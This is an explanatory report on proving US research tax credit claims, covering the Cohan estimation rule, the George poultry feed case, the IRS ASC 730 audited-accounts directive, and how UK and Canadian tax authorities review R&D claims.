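Companies complained, and the Treasury suspended the rules at the end of January, after four weeks. In December, the IRS (2001) proposed dropping the documentation requirement. Congress had said in 1999 that the credit should not depend on "unreasonable recordkeeping requirements", and the IRS concluded that research varied too much between companies for one kind of record to suit them all. It also acknowledged that claiming the credit often requires records that a company has no other reason to keep, which burdens both companies and examiners. Under the new approach, the IRS could not refuse a credit just because a company kept its records in an unusual way, if they were usable and detailed enough. The IRS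 (2004) confirmed in its final regulations that only the general record-keeping rules for taxpayers would apply.

In practice, examiners still favour contemporaneous records. The IRS told them in 2005 to base their examinations on such records and to use testimony to evaluate or supplement them. The IRS's *Research Credit Claims Audit Techniques Guide* (2008) adds that examiners should ask whether a witness did the research and how long ago. According to Accounting Today, most IRS agents rely on recent court cases to decide how much evidence is enough, because the rules leave so much to their judgement. A court's treatment of one company's documents can therefore affect many other audits, even if the decision does not formally bind anyone else.

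### When a court will estimate

If a company has no contemporaneous record of an expense, a court can sometimes estimate the amount under the Cohan rule. The rule is named after George M. Cohan, a Broadway entertainer who kept no accounts of his spending on travel and entertaining. In 1930 the Second Circuit held that he should be allowed some deduction because he had clearly spent money.

In *George v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, Judge Greaves (2026) explains how the rule applies to the research credit. The company must first prove that it did some qualified research. It must then give the court enough evidence for an informed estimate of the cost. Even if it does both, the court may decline to make an estimate.

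Suppose the pump maker from the previous section paid an engineer $150,000 and kept no time sheets. Test reports prove that she experimented with pump designs, and her colleagues testify that this took about half the year. A court could estimate $75,000 of research wages. If nobody could say how long the experiments took, the court would have no basis for an estimate. If the evidence showed only that she spent half the year on "product development", the court would not estimate an amount at all, because the company would not have proved that she did any qualified research.

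The IRS's 2005 guide sets a stricter rule that a company cannot use an estimate if the gap in its records is its own fault. The 1930 decision let the tax tribunal hold poor records against Cohan when choosing a figure, but did not require it to choose zero. Applied strictly, the IRS's condition would rule out most estimates, since companies without time records have usually chosen not to keep them. The Fudims, the married inventors, had kept no time records, yet the Tax Court accepted their estimate because other evidence supported it.

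The IRS's 2008 guide uses *Eustace v. Commissioner* as its preferred example. The company in the case, Applied Systems, had not claimed the credit on its original returns for 1990 to 1992. A new tax manager later interviewed some of the staff and listed the salaries of the 227 employees, out of 450, who he believed had done qualifying work. Six employees testified at the trial. The Tax Court called the reconstruction "unreliable, inaccurate, incomplete, and wholly insufficient" and refused to estimate an amount.

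The Fudims' evidence concerned two people working on one invention, whereas in another case six witnesses could not establish what more than 200 of their colleagues had done several years earlier.

### George's chickens

In *George*, the court sorted good evidence from bad within a single claim. George's is one of the largest poultry companies in the United States and was processing about 3.5 million chickens a week. Its owner, Gary George, had never heard of the research credit until his accountants suggested a credit study. In August 2014 the company hired the consulting firm alliantgroup to prepare one.

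The consultants identified about $63 million of research expenses for 2012 to 2014, all of it spent on chicken feed. They did not claim any wages because working out how much time staff had spent on research would have taken too much effort for the credit it would earn. The IRS rejected the entire claim. Greaves said the court had to decide whether the research or the research credit study came first.

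The company had good reasons to experiment. Its main drug against a common gut parasite had gone off the market in 2011, and customers were starting to ask for chickens raised without antibiotics. Suppliers had tested their products in laboratories, but experts for both sides agreed that the results might not hold on a commercial farm.

The claim covered seven trials or groups of trials. The company raised its chickens on farms under contracts that each covered several flocks, so the court used the contracts to work out which chickens had been part of an experiment.

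| Trial | What the company said it tested | What the evidence showed | Feed costs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salinomycin | A higher dose of a parasite drug, combined with other drugs | Recipes had the usual dose, and the only other drug the company named appeared once, after most of the trial period | None |
| HatchPak and Tylan | A parasite vaccine, with an antibiotic to prevent its side effects | Recipes, dates and testimony identified the flocks under 14 contracts | $5,115,281 for 2012, none for 2013 |
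| Probiotics | Three products to improve gut health | Recipes recorded two of the products but not the third, which went into drinking water | $7,280,578 for 2013 |
| Phytase | Different doses of an enzyme that helps chickens digest phosphorus | Recipes had the same dose throughout | None |
| Laryngotracheitis | New ways of vaccinating against a respiratory disease | Nobody could date the earlier trials, but a written protocol identified some flocks in 2014 | $1,521,039 for 2014 |
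| Vaxxitek | The lowest effective dose of another vaccine | No record gave the doses, and three witnesses gave three different periods | None |
| Ross 708 | Whether a different breed would make better large chickens | Breed codes, cost records and a university report identified the flocks and results | $398,520 for 2014 |

In total, the court allowed $14.3 million of expenses, or about 23% of the claim.

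### Why some trials counted

Testimony and company records together proved that the HatchPak trial took place. Employees testified that they ran it in the second half of 2012 on farms owned by the George family or company staff. The nutritionist had created a separate series of feed recipes, numbered in the 800s, without the drugs that would have made the vaccine useless. The recipe dates matched the dates when the flocks were on the farms. The company also recorded the feed cost of every contract, so the court could check the amount. It had kept these records to run the business and pay its farmers, so Greaves had no reason to doubt their accuracy.

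The company had no time sheets showing that at least 80% of its research activity was experimentation, but the court accepted testimony and documents about what the staff had done. Little Sandy Coal had tried to prove the same fraction from the novelty of its ships, which doesn't show how much of the research activity was experimentation.

In 2013 the company repeated the HatchPak trial, but the court held that the repeat no longer counted as research. The company's main veterinarian testified that the combination "worked like a charm" in 2012, and he and the production manager had expected it to keep working. When it failed, the company argued that this proved the result had been uncertain all along, but a court judges uncertainty by the information available when the work began.

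This ruling cost the company little, because 18 of the 20 contracts in the 2013 HatchPak trial also covered flocks that had received one of the two well-documented probiotics. The feed for those flocks counted as part of the probiotic trials, even though the probiotics did not improve the chickens.

For the Salinomycin and phytase projects, the records contradicted the company's account. Greaves wrote that each project "appears promising" as the company described it. The company said it had varied the doses, but its own recipes showed no sign of that. One recipe included another drug with Salinomycin, but it was dated 3 April 2012. By the next day, the flocks under six of the 12 contracts had already gone to slaughter, and nobody could show that the others had eaten the new feed.

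The claim for the third probiotic, Floramax, failed for a different reason. The court accepted that the trials were qualified research, because the company had given Floramax to some flocks, compared them with others and found no difference. But the company had put Floramax in the drinking water, so the feed recipes did not show which flocks had received it. The consultants had a list, but the court did not know how they had compiled it and would not rely on it alone. The court therefore had no basis for working out the cost of the research.

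Incomplete records could still support part of a claim. In 2014 the company tested whether giving chicks a mild vaccine in the hatchery would reduce the side effects of a stronger one later. It claimed the feed for flocks under 133 contracts. Under a protocol dated 2 September 2014, all large chickens in a certain area would receive the mild vaccine from then on, along with some small ones. Of the 24 contracts whose flocks had started after that date, six were for large chickens. The court allowed those six, but it could not tell which of the small chickens had been included.

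The quality of the taxpayer's documentation decided the court's findings on most of the trials. However, the second HatchPak trial failed because of what the company already knew, and the amount allowed also depended heavily on a legal ruling about feed. KPMG (2026) therefore overstates the role of documentation when it concludes that the findings "turned entirely on the quality of the taxpayer's documentation."

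### Why all the feed counted

The IRS argued that the company was only looking for a cheaper way to produce the same chicken. If so, the company's trials would have been process trials like those in *Union Carbide*, and it could have counted only the extra costs of experimenting. Those costs would have excluded most of the feed, because the chickens would have eaten it anyway and the company sold them as usual.

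Greaves found that the successful trials were meant to improve the product by raising healthier, more uniform chickens that needed fewer antibiotics. The experimental chickens were therefore pilot models. The company had to raise them to full weight to find out whether a treatment worked, so everything they ate was a cost of the experiment. This was true even for HatchPak, which staff sprayed on the chicks instead of mixing into their feed.

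In the Ross 708 trial, the company raised one house of the new breed and two houses of its usual breed for comparison. The $398,520 that the court allowed includes the feed for all three houses, so the company earned a credit for feeding its usual chickens an almost ordinary diet. The comparison was necessary to the experiment, but the company would presumably have raised and fed chickens in those houses anyway.

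### The missing base years

The company used the simplified formula, so it also needed to prove its research expenses for 2009 to 2011. The consultants had estimated these by calculating that research made up an average of 10.23% of feed costs in 2012 to 2014 and applying that percentage to the earlier years.

The court rejected the estimate. The percentage was far too high because it included all the expenses the court had just disallowed, and the company had no independent evidence of how much research it did in those years. Board minutes mentioned comparisons of breeds and improvements to ventilation, but too briefly to show that this was experimentation. Two specialists testified about their attempts to cure an illness that had stunted many of the chickens from 2010 onwards. Greaves thought this work "could very well be qualified research", but nobody could say how many flocks it involved,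 and the veterinarian could not name the farms.

The court therefore treated the company as having spent nothing on research from 2009 to 2011, which reduced its credit rate to 6%. The last column below shows what it could have received at the 14% rate if it had proved even a trivial amount of research in each of those years. All credits are shown before any reduction for also deducting the expenses.

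| Year | Expenses claimed | Expenses allowed | Credit at 6% | Possible credit at 14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $16,450,745 | $5,115,281 | $307,000 | $716,000 |
| 2013 | $29,478,367 | $7,280,578 | $437,000 | $900,000 |
| 2014 | $17,025,243 | $1,919,559 | $115,000 | $0 |

The missing records could have cost the company as much as $757,000 over the three years, but they helped it in 2014. Because it could not prove any research in 2011, it received a credit of 6% of its full 2014 expenses. The 14% formula would have given it nothing, because the court had allowed so much for 2012 and 2013 that the amount subtracted would have been at least $2.07 million, more than the company's 2014 expenses.

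On the same basis, the company had claimed credits of about $4.8 million. It ended up with about $859,000.

### Why no penalty followed

The IRS also wanted penalties of $106,063 for 2014 and $95,256 for 2016, when the Georges used credit carried forward. Taxpayers can avoid such penalties if they had reasonable cause for their mistake and acted in good faith. To use professional advice as a defense, they must show that the adviser was competent, that they gave the adviser the necessary and accurate information, and that they actually relied on the advice.

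The court found that the Georges met these conditions. The firm specialised in tax credits, and its lead consultant had completed about 300 research credit studies by the time of the trial. The company had opened its books and made staff available for interviews. The IRS cited a footnote in *Betz*, where the Tax Court had said that relying on the same firm was inconsistent with ordinary business care. But the court had accepted a claimant's reliance on the firm in *Suder*, and Greaves found the Georges' situation closer to that case.

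A company that hires a well-regarded consultant and gives it full access can therefore have more than three-quarters of its claimed expenses disallowed without paying a penalty. This seems fair to the owner of a poultry business who doesn't know tax law, but it also means that the threat of a penalty may do little to discourage companies from accepting a consultant's generous estimate.

### Wheat samples and *Siemer Milling*

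The IRS compared the probiotic trials to *Siemer Milling*, a 2019 case about a wheat miller. Siemer had milled samples of new wheat varieties from suppliers and measured their composition and yield to see whether it could use them in its products. This sounds much like a poultry company trying out suppliers' probiotics.

Siemer got no credit for the project. It had not identified the product or process it was trying to improve, and it failed to establish a process of experimentation. The Tax Court thought its work was closer to testing several software packages and choosing the one that suited it best.

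Greaves found ample evidence of how the poultry company had designed its trials. Its staff had questioned the suppliers and predicted which probiotics would improve gut health. They tested Floramax against untreated flocks, found no benefit, and moved on to the other two products, which they compared with earlier flocks from the same farms. Siemer may have reasoned similarly without leaving evidence of it, so the Siemer ruling does not show that testing suppliers' samples can never be research.

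Old records can defeat a claim as well as support one. Siemer also claimed to be uncertain whether a machine could run at more than 3,600 revolutions per minute, but the court held that the company had already answered that question by running it at 5,000.

### Credit studies written afterwards

The IRS's 2008 guide describes how consultants typically prepare a credit study. They assess whether a claim looks worthwhile, then collect accounts, interview employees, look for surviving evidence, and compile it all into a submission with the calculations. Companies often submitted these studies late in an audit, when examiners had other work to finish. The IRS was concerned that some audits had reviewed the consultant's method without examining the credit itself.

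The guide tells examiners to consider rejecting a claim, or returning it for more work, if it relies too heavily on interviews and estimates. They should also reject extrapolations from projects that a consultant picked by judgement, because nobody can measure how far a hand-picked group differs from the rest. If a consultant chooses 20 projects out of 200, finds that 15 qualify, and claims 75% of all the spending, the IRS will accept only the expenses proved for those 15.

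Contingency fees make examiners more suspicious because a consultant who receives a percentage of the credit earns more from a larger claim. According to the guide, some fee agreements also give the consultant control over how the claim is resolved, so the company might not be free to settle. Under the guide, examiners should request the engagement letter, which is the contract between the company and its consultant, and consider a summons if the company refuses. The letter can also show which employees the consultant planned to interview and how thoroughly it meant to examine the base years.

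*George* supports the IRS's view that a study is not proof. The consultants spent 700 to 800 hours on two reports totaling nearly 100 pages. The IRS's expert, a professor of animal science, concluded that the reports did not contain enough information to show that the company had followed the scientific method. The company's own expert agreed with her about the reports but found that the underlying records did show this.

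Yet the study was useful where the court could check it. Greaves accepted the consultants' feed calculations because they matched the company's cost records, but rejected their lists of flocks because he could not tell where the lists came from. He did not reject the claim merely because a consultant wrote the report years later, but the claim failed wherever the report was the only evidence.

The same reasoning applies to project descriptions written with AI, which companies now use, according to Roberson and colleagues. An AI model can easily describe any project in terms of uncertainty, alternatives and evaluation. For refund claims, the IRS requires a description of what the company did and how, and it does not accept wording that merely repeats the law. An AI-written account could meet that requirement if it drew on real test records. But a well-written description of the Salinomycin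 trial, whether by a person or an AI, would still have conflicted with the feed recipes.

### How much record-keeping is worth it?

GAO's 2009 report on the credit describes a trade-off. Stricter record-keeping rules make the credit more expensive to claim and so reduce the incentive to do research, while looser rules make it easier for companies to claim the credit for other spending. GAO recommended that the Treasury bring the IRS and companies together to develop standards of proof based on companies' normal accounts. The standards would exclude the practices that worried the IRS most, such as broad surveys of managers and claims filed long after the research.

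Documenting a claim can be a real burden for companies. Engineers can design a pump without recording how much of their week they spend on experimentation, so they keep such records only for the tax authority. George's gave up any credit for wages because calculating them would have been too much work. A strict rule can also deny credit for research that took place, as it did with the Floramax trials, so the disallowed 77% of the company's claim does not measure how much of it was false.

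The IRS can reply that it has no other way to protect itself. Nobody from the agency saw the chickens, and the company's staff sincerely described dose trials that its recipes did not support. They could no longer reliably remember even what year some trials took place. If the court had accepted the study as written, the company would have received more than five times the credit it could prove.

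Under the documentation rule that the Treasury dropped in 2001, a dated page at the start of each trial would have shown when the company tested its vaccination methods, but not which flocks it used. With that rule in place, the company might also have lost its credit for the 2012 HatchPak trial, which the court reconstructed from recipes and testimony without mentioning any written plan.

A company and the tax agency can also agree in advance on which records the company will keep. Under the IRS's *Recordkeeping Agreement Pilot Program Involving Credit for Increasing Research Activities* (2004), a company that kept the agreed records would automatically satisfy the record-keeping rules. The 2005 guide suggests negotiating such an agreement at the end of an audit, when both sides have just found out what was missing.

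The companies' complaint about cost is strongest for detailed time records and weakest for basic facts about an experiment. George's already knew the feed cost of every contract to a fraction of a penny. To claim the credit for Floramax, it also needed a list of the farms where its staff had put the product in the water. Excluding flocks that counted under the HatchPak trial, the missing list affected 31 contracts and probably several million dollars of feed.

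## Can audited accounts replace a project-by-project audit?

Many large companies publish a figure for their research spending in accounts that an independent accountant audits. Since 2017 the IRS has let companies base much of their credit claim on that figure instead of proving the cost of each project. The Silicon Valley Tax Directors Group worked out the arrangement with the IRS through the agency's industry issue resolution programme, according to The Tax Adviser's *A new safe harbor for LB&I taxpayer R&D credits* (2018).

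The arrangement is a directive to IRS examiners, not a law. The IRS first issued it in 2017 as *Guidance for allowance of the Credit for Increasing Research Activities*. A 2020 revision under the same title applies to tax periods ending on or after 31 July 2020. If a company meets the directive's conditions, examiners accept its audited research expense, after set adjustments, as sufficient evidence of its qualified research expenses.

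The audited figure comes from ASC 730, the US accounting rule for research and development costs. The rule defines which activities and costs count and requires a company to disclose the total it expensed in each period.

### Which companies can use the directive

To qualify, a company must have assets of at least $10 million, have a full independent audit under US accounting standards, and show its research expense on a separate line of its income statement or in a note to the accounts. The 2020 version also requires the company to use the same accounts to reconcile its reported profit with its taxable income. An accountant's review short of a full audit doesn't qualify, and neither does an audit in which the accountant disagreed with the research figure.

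The company has to use the method on its original tax return, but it can decide each year whether to do so.

The requirement for a separate research figure excludes some companies that do plenty of research. The IRS's *Revised ASC 730 Directive* (2021), a guide for examiners, describes a company that discloses $800 million of "product development and design" costs. The company cannot separate research, as ASC 730 defines it, from the rest of that work in its books, so it cannot use the directive.

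### From the audited figure to the claim

The company starts with its published research expense and subtracts whatever the credit does not cover or the IRS does not want to accept without an examination. The table shows the steps for an invented company.

| Step | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Research expense in the audited accounts | | $300 million |
| Remove foreign subsidiaries' research | −$40 million | $260 million |
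| Remove costs outside ASC 730, such as internal-use software | −$30 million | $230 million |
| Remove quality testing, rent, depreciation, travel and overheads | −$55 million | $175 million |
| Remove research done for clients or by outside contractors | −$25 million | $150 million |
| Remove the remaining staff costs recorded in the accounts | −$130 million | $20 million |
| Add taxable wages, up to the directive's limits | +$104.5 million | $124.5 million |

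The $20 million left before the last step is for supplies and rented computers. The company replaces the staff costs in its accounts with taxable wages, the only staff costs Section 41 counts, and the two amounts can differ considerably.

Some of the costs the directive removes could still earn credit. For example, a company can normally count 65% of what it pays an outside researcher, but under the directive it subtracts the whole payment. The IRS explained in its first set of answers to companies' questions that the directive's adjustments are mechanical, whereas finding out who funded the research requires reading a contract. The company can claim the subtracted costs separately, and examiners treat that part of the claim like any other.

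The subtractions can be large. In one of the examiner guide's examples, a software company reports $2 billion of research expense. It removes $200 million for foreign subsidiaries, $400 million for software that customers use only through the cloud, and $300 million for routine engineering during early commercial production. That leaves $1.1 billion before it removes overheads or contract costs.

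The directive excludes cloud software because accountants generally treat a program as internal-use if customers cannot take possession of it and run it themselves. Section 41 defines internal-use software differently, and software that a company sells to customers online may not meet that definition. The Tax Adviser suggested that the IRS had large technology companies in mind and that the directive might do little for other industries. But a technology company that sells only cloud services would have to claim most of its research outside the directive.

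### Counting 95% of wages

For wages, the directive divides the staff of a company's research departments into three groups. Individual contributors manage nobody, and first-level managers manage only individual contributors. Anyone who manages another manager is an upper-level manager, even if they also supervise researchers directly.

The company counts 95% of the taxable wages of the first two groups, including gains on stock options. It can then add something for the upper-level managers:

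upper-level managers' wages = the smaller of 10% of the amount already counted and what the company paid them

Suppose the individual contributors and first-level managers earned $100 million between them. The company counts $95 million of that, plus at most $9.5 million for upper-level managers, for a total of at most $104.5 million. If it paid the upper-level managers $15 million, it counts only $9.5 million, but if it paid them $6 million, it counts all of it. These percentages are the same in the 2017 and 2020 versions.

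A company that wants to count more of its upper-level managers' pay than the limit allows must leave all of those managers' pay out of the directive calculation and justify its figure in an ordinary examination. It cannot claim the excluded 5% of other employees' wages at all.

The IRS's *FAQs* on the directive state that the usual 80% rule for employees' time does not apply. In the agency's example, an individual contributor earns $50,000 and does 15% of the work abroad. The usual rule would count all $50,000. Under the directive, the company removes the 15% and counts 95% of the remaining $42,500, or $40,375.

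The IRS says it based the 10% limit on data that companies volunteered, the results of past examinations, and discussions with people outside the agency. The limit therefore reflects typical companies, or at least those willing to share their data, rather than what any particular manager did. If a company charges a chief operating officer's pay to a research department, it can include some of that pay without answering the questions that defeated the claim in *Moore*.

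### What the company signs and keeps

Someone authorised to sign the company's tax return must certify, under penalty of perjury, that the company calculated the figure by the directive's method. They also certify that the information it gave the IRS is true, correct and complete to the best of their knowledge.

The certification does not include a statement that each project passed the four tests. On one line of the calculation, the company does subtract "all other items" ineligible under Section 41, but the IRS's examples for that line are types of cost, such as rent and travel.

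The 2020 version lists 12 kinds of documents that the company must keep and supply on request. They include:

- the audited accounts, with the auditor's opinion
- the research departments and ledger accounts behind the published figure
- the name, wages, job title, department and reporting level of each employee whose pay it added
- contracts for research it did for others or paid others to do
- a written explanation of how it identified costs outside ASC 730, or how it checked that there were none
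- evidence of its internal controls, the procedures it uses to prevent or catch errors in its accounts.

A company can show that its controls work by explaining who tests them and how often, how it moves employees into and out of research departments, and what stops managers from overriding the rules. The IRS also suggests tracing a single research cost from purchase to the published accounts. Its suggestions do not include time sheets, test results or descriptions of experiments.

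An examiner can use these documents to find accounting errors. In one of the guide's examples, a company should have subtracted $94 million of ineligible costs but subtracted only $74 million. It had offset the other $20 million with wages from accounts that were never part of its published research expense, so the examiner disallowed the offset.

In another example, a team earning $1 million spent 60% of its time on cloud software and 40% on a product that customers could install. The company claimed the cloud work outside the directive but also included 95% of the team's pay in its directive calculation, so it counted the cloud work twice. The examiner removed the cloud work from the directive amount, a correction that, like the previous one, did not require anyone to understand the software.

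The 2020 revision made it easier to check the costs a company removes because they fall outside ASC 730. Suppose a company's published research expense is $1,000, including $200 for foreign subsidiaries and $250 for costs outside ASC 730. Under the 2017 version, the company removed the $250 before filling in the form, so the form started from $750. The form now starts from the published $1,000 and shows each subtraction. The result is $550 either way, but an examiner can now match the first line to the audited accounts.

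The IRS also made its promise more conditional. In its 2017 directive, it told examiners not to challenge a figure that a company had certified and calculated correctly. Under the 2020 version, the company's documents must support the figure to the examiners' satisfaction. If they don't, an IRS manager can decide that the directive does not apply.

### Still in use in 2026

The 2020 directive still operates, although the IRS has labelled its web page for the directive as historical and says there that it may not reflect current law. The IRS instructions for Form 6765 tell eligible companies how to report an amount under the directive, and the final version came out on 6 February 2026, according to KPMG's *Final updated instructions for Form 6765* (2026). In July 2026 the IRS still listed both versions of the directive on its page about the form.

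The changes to Section 174 have not removed the basis for the directive's calculation. They determine when a company deducts research costs from its taxable income, whereas the calculation starts from the costs the company records as expenses in its published accounts, which follow ASC 730. However, the directive still cites the old Section 174, and the IRS lists no revision after 2020.

The directive has become more useful now that most companies must list their projects in Section G. A company enters its whole directive amount on one line, and if that is at least 80% of its research expenses, it does not have to list any projects individually. Suppose the company in the table also claims $20 million for contract research and cloud software. Its directive amount is $124.5 million of the $144.5 million total, or 86%, so it can enter the other $20 million on a second line. If an examiner asks,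 it must still show which projects the $20 million paid for.

### What the IRS gives up

The IRS introduced the directive because working out the correct credit independently was a significant burden for both companies and examiners. A company that uses the directive can avoid surveying its engineers about their time and arguing over individual projects, and the IRS can assign its own engineers to other work.

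When the IRS relies on audited accounts, it accepts a less accurate figure for research spending. The Joint Committee on Taxation (2023) summarises the accounting definition of research as discovering new knowledge and translating research findings into a plan or design. To qualify for the credit under Section 41, research must also involve a process of experimentation. Turning a proven idea into a detailed design might therefore count as research in the accounts but not for the credit.

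Suppose all the work behind the $100 million payroll meets the accounting definition, but each employee spends only 70% of their time on qualified research. A perfect project-by-project audit would allow $70 million. Under the directive, the company counts $95 million, before adding anything for upper-level managers. Under the simplified formula, the extra $25 million adds $3.5 million to the company's credit in the first year. If the company has overstated its research by the same amount in each of the previous three years, the gain falls to $1.75 million.

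The directive can also understate eligible wages. If every employee spent at least 80% of their time on qualified research, the audit would allow the full $100 million, while the directive would exclude $5 million of it unless the company could make up the difference with upper-level managers' pay. But a company can choose its method each year, so it has a reason to use the directive when it overstates eligible wages and avoid it when it understates them.

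The rule that base years must be consistent with the current year limits this advantage. The IRS does not require a company to recalculate its base years by the directive's method, but examiners can still question those years after accepting the current year's figure.

The company doesn't get complete certainty either. The directive does not bind the IRS's appeals office, which can ask what the company can prove under Section 41 itself. If an examiner decides that a company does not qualify for the directive, the company might need project records that it had thought unnecessary. The directive also doesn't protect companies from penalties. The Tax Adviser warned that some companies would have to change their accounting systems, or even reorganise their departments, to produce the necessary figures.

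### Why the audited figure has to be close already

The IRS relies on auditors to stop companies from inflating the starting figure. It says that regulators oversee accounting firms and that most accountants would not risk their licences to falsify a research expense. In earlier answers, it also said that a company that committed accounting fraud would probably breach its loan agreements and have to repay its debts at once.

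These are good reasons to trust that a company spent the money, but weaker reasons to trust that it put the money in the right category. Inventing $10 million of research costs would lower a company's reported profit by $10 million, while relabelling $10 million of ordinary engineering costs as research would leave its profit unchanged. An auditor should object if the research figure becomes materially wrong, but an error too small to matter to investors could still be worth a lot in tax. Examiners look for this kind of relabelling when they compare the research figure with the company's departments, ledgers and staff lists.

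The adjustments work only because most of the spending left after them is probably qualified research. An examiner can remove rent or foreign research by finding the right account, but no account separates experimentation from other design work. If only 30% of the payroll in the earlier example were for qualified research, the IRS would accept more than three times the correct amount, even if the company followed every instruction and the auditor made no mistakes.

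The IRS says it will consider revising the directive if the accounting definition of research changes significantly, and may reconsider relying on audited figures if financial reporting rules change. It could write the directive only because companies already had to measure something close to qualified research for their investors, whereas AI developers' accounts have no audited line for safety spending.

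## Who judges the science in other countries, and when?

In the United States, the tax agency decides whether a company's work was research, usually after the company has claimed the credit. In Germany, a separate technical body judges each project before the tax office considers the claim. Canada's tax agency employs scientific specialists to judge the science. The United Kingdom relies mostly on tax caseworkers, who look at the science after a claim arrives, but it has begun testing earlier decisions for small companies.

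### A shared definition of research

Many national definitions draw on the *Frascati Manual*, a guide to measuring research from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Under the manual's five criteria, research must be novel, creative, systematic and uncertain in its outcome, and its results must be transferable or reproducible. The German tax test is based on these criteria, according to *Die Forschungszulage in der Praxis* (2026), a presentation by the German chemical industry association VCI.

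The Canadian definition is similar. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Claim Review Manual for Research and Technology Advisors* describes a research project as an attempt to advance science or technology by overcoming uncertainty. Qualified people must investigate systematically, by experiment or analysis. Much of the work that passes the American process-of-experimentation test would probably fit this description too.

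The OECD wrote the Frascati Manual for statisticians, who can tolerate some mistakes about individual companies if the national total is roughly right. A tax office has to decide each claim it examines, and the company can appeal. The manual's five criteria for R&D don't settle how uncertain a project must be, or whose knowledge counts when deciding whether something is new.

### The UK's competent professional

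Under the UK government's definition, a project is research and development if it seeks an advance in science or technology by resolving a scientific or technological uncertainty. The advance must be in the field's overall knowledge or capability, not just the company's own. Uncertainty exists only if a "competent professional" working in the field could not readily find or deduce the answer. A competent professional is someone who understands the relevant principles, knows the current state of the field, and has experience and a successful record in it.

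Suppose a pump maker does not know which alloy will survive in salt water. In the United States, the work could pass the Section 174 test if the information available to the company did not settle the question. In the UK, it would fail if an experienced metallurgist could readily have given the answer. The British rule is close to the "common knowledge" requirement that the US Treasury dropped in 2001. However, work can still qualify in the UK if a competitor has already solved the problem but keeps the solution confidential.

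The competent professional usually works for or advises the company claiming the credit. An officer of HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, may therefore have to assess the opinion of an expert the company chose, in a field the officer has never studied.

HMRC lost a case in 2024 partly for this reason. In *Get Onbord Ltd v HMRC*, a company had used AI to automate identity and risk checks on new customers. HMRC considered this a routine use of existing technology. The company had evidence from a competent professional that it was not, and HMRC produced no technical expert to contradict him. The First-tier Tribunal, which hears tax appeals, held that the company had made a sufficient initial case and that HMRC then needed evidence to answer it.

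The company still had the overall burden of proof, as a claimant does in the United States, and the ruling does not bind other tribunals. But it suggests that a British tax officer who doubts an expert's account may need another expert to rebut it.

### What HMRC sees before it decides

Companies claimed £8.2 billion of UK research relief for 2024–25 (Ingham, *R&D tax credit claims fall 17 per cent*, 2026). Until August 2023, about half of claimants sent HMRC no supporting information with their claims, according to HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024). Every claimant must now complete an additional information form, which HMRC uses to decide which claims to examine. The company must also name the officer responsible for the claim and any adviser who helped prepare it.

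For accounting periods from April 2023, some companies, mainly those new to the relief, must also tell HMRC in advance that they intend to claim. They can do this up to six months after the accounting period ends, so HMRC may not hear about the research while it is under way. But the deadline makes it harder for a consultant to persuade a company to claim for work that ended years ago. Under a similar rule, the poultry company in *George*, which had not heard of the research credit until 2014, might have lost its claim for 2012.

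Software screens every UK claim for signs of risk. HMRC then either pays the claim or selects it for a check, which it generally has 12 months from the date of the claim to open. Some checks begin after payment, so a company may have to return money it has already spent. Excluding claims handled by its large business teams, HMRC checked 17% of claims in 2023–24, up from 10% a year earlier. It raised the share because of a high rate of error and fraud.

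Companies and their advisers have complained that the caseworkers who carry out these checks lack expertise in the sectors they judge, particularly on scientific and technical points. HMRC's *Research and development tax relief advance clearances* (2025), which summarises 110 consultation responses, reports this as a recurring concern. Respondents wanted caseworkers to have better training and access to specialists, so that decisions would be more consistent.

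Most of these respondents claim the relief or help others claim it, so they would benefit if HMRC refused fewer claims. Their criticism is still plausible because the UK definition depends heavily on what specialists know. An officer can check whether a company has named a metallurgist, but needs some knowledge of metallurgy to recognise a problem that only looks difficult.

HMRC has set up a panel of six independent experts in fields such as AI, life sciences and advanced manufacturing. The panel advises on guidance and on developments in each field, but it does not assess individual claims. Its advice might help an officer understand how engineers normally test a new alloy, but the officer still has to decide whether the company claiming the credit went beyond that.

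### Asking HMRC in advance

Small companies that have never claimed the relief can ask HMRC for "advance assurance". If HMRC agrees that a project qualifies, it accepts the company's claims for that project for up to three accounting periods, as long as the work stays as described, according to the accountants' professional body ICAEW (2025).

Very few companies ask HMRC to clear their R&D tax relief claims in advance. HMRC's consultation document *R&D tax relief advance clearances* (2025) reports about 80 applications in 2023–24 from roughly 11,500 eligible companies, or 0.7%. Respondents blamed narrow eligibility, slow processing and vague feedback. Some advisers said their clients thought applying would invite scrutiny.

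Those clients had a point, because if HMRC checks about one claim in six, a company that just files its claim will probably face no questions, while one that applies for assurance is certain to face some. ICAEW's members similarly predicted in its *R&D tax relief advance clearance consultation* (2025) that many claimants would wait and deal with HMRC's questions only if selected.

In its consultation, HMRC acknowledged that a voluntary service does little to stop abuse. Companies making doubtful claims can avoid it, and so can badly informed ones that don't realise they are making a mistake. Honest applicants would then take up staff time that HMRC could have spent on risky claims. HMRC therefore suggested making assurance compulsory in sectors with a very high rate of wrong claims. It ruled out full assurance for everyone because it has too few experts.

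Respondents mostly preferred a voluntary service, and many thought decisions were best made just before the claim, when a company knows what work it did. The government chose to test a voluntary service limited to particular questions. According to Business Wales' *Research and Development (R&D) tax relief targeted Advance Assurance pilot*, the pilot began on 18 May 2026, will last 12 months and is free.

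Under HMRC's *Apply for targeted advance assurance*, a small or medium-sized company can ask about up to two points, such as whether a project meets the definition of research or which party can claim for work that one company contracts to another. The company supplies an outline of the project, its expected spending, the types of records it holds and the details of its competent professional. HMRC aims to answer within 40 calendar days. A company cannot appeal against a refusal or apply again, but it can still claim the relief and argue its case later.

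The pilot separates questions that an ordinary claim combines. A company that is confident about its payroll but unsure whether its software project is research can ask about the software alone and get an answer while the amount remains open.

### Canada's two reviewers

When the Canada Revenue Agency does a full review of a claim under its Scientific Research and Experimental Development (SR&ED) programme, a research and technology advisor determines whether the work was eligible and a financial reviewer examines the spending, according to the agency's *The SR&ED Review Process*. The two reviewers report to different managers.

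An American examiner can ask an IRS engineer for help, but in Canada a technical advisor ordinarily judges the science while a financial reviewer checks the costs. The two have to work together. Suppose a company claims 70% of an engineer's salary for a project. The financial reviewer can confirm the salary from payroll records, but if the advisor finds that only two of the project's four tasks were research, someone has to work out how much of the engineer's time those two tasks took. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Financial Claim Review Manual* requires the reviewers to coordinate throughout and lets them interview the company together. The company normally has 30 days to respond to their proposed changes.

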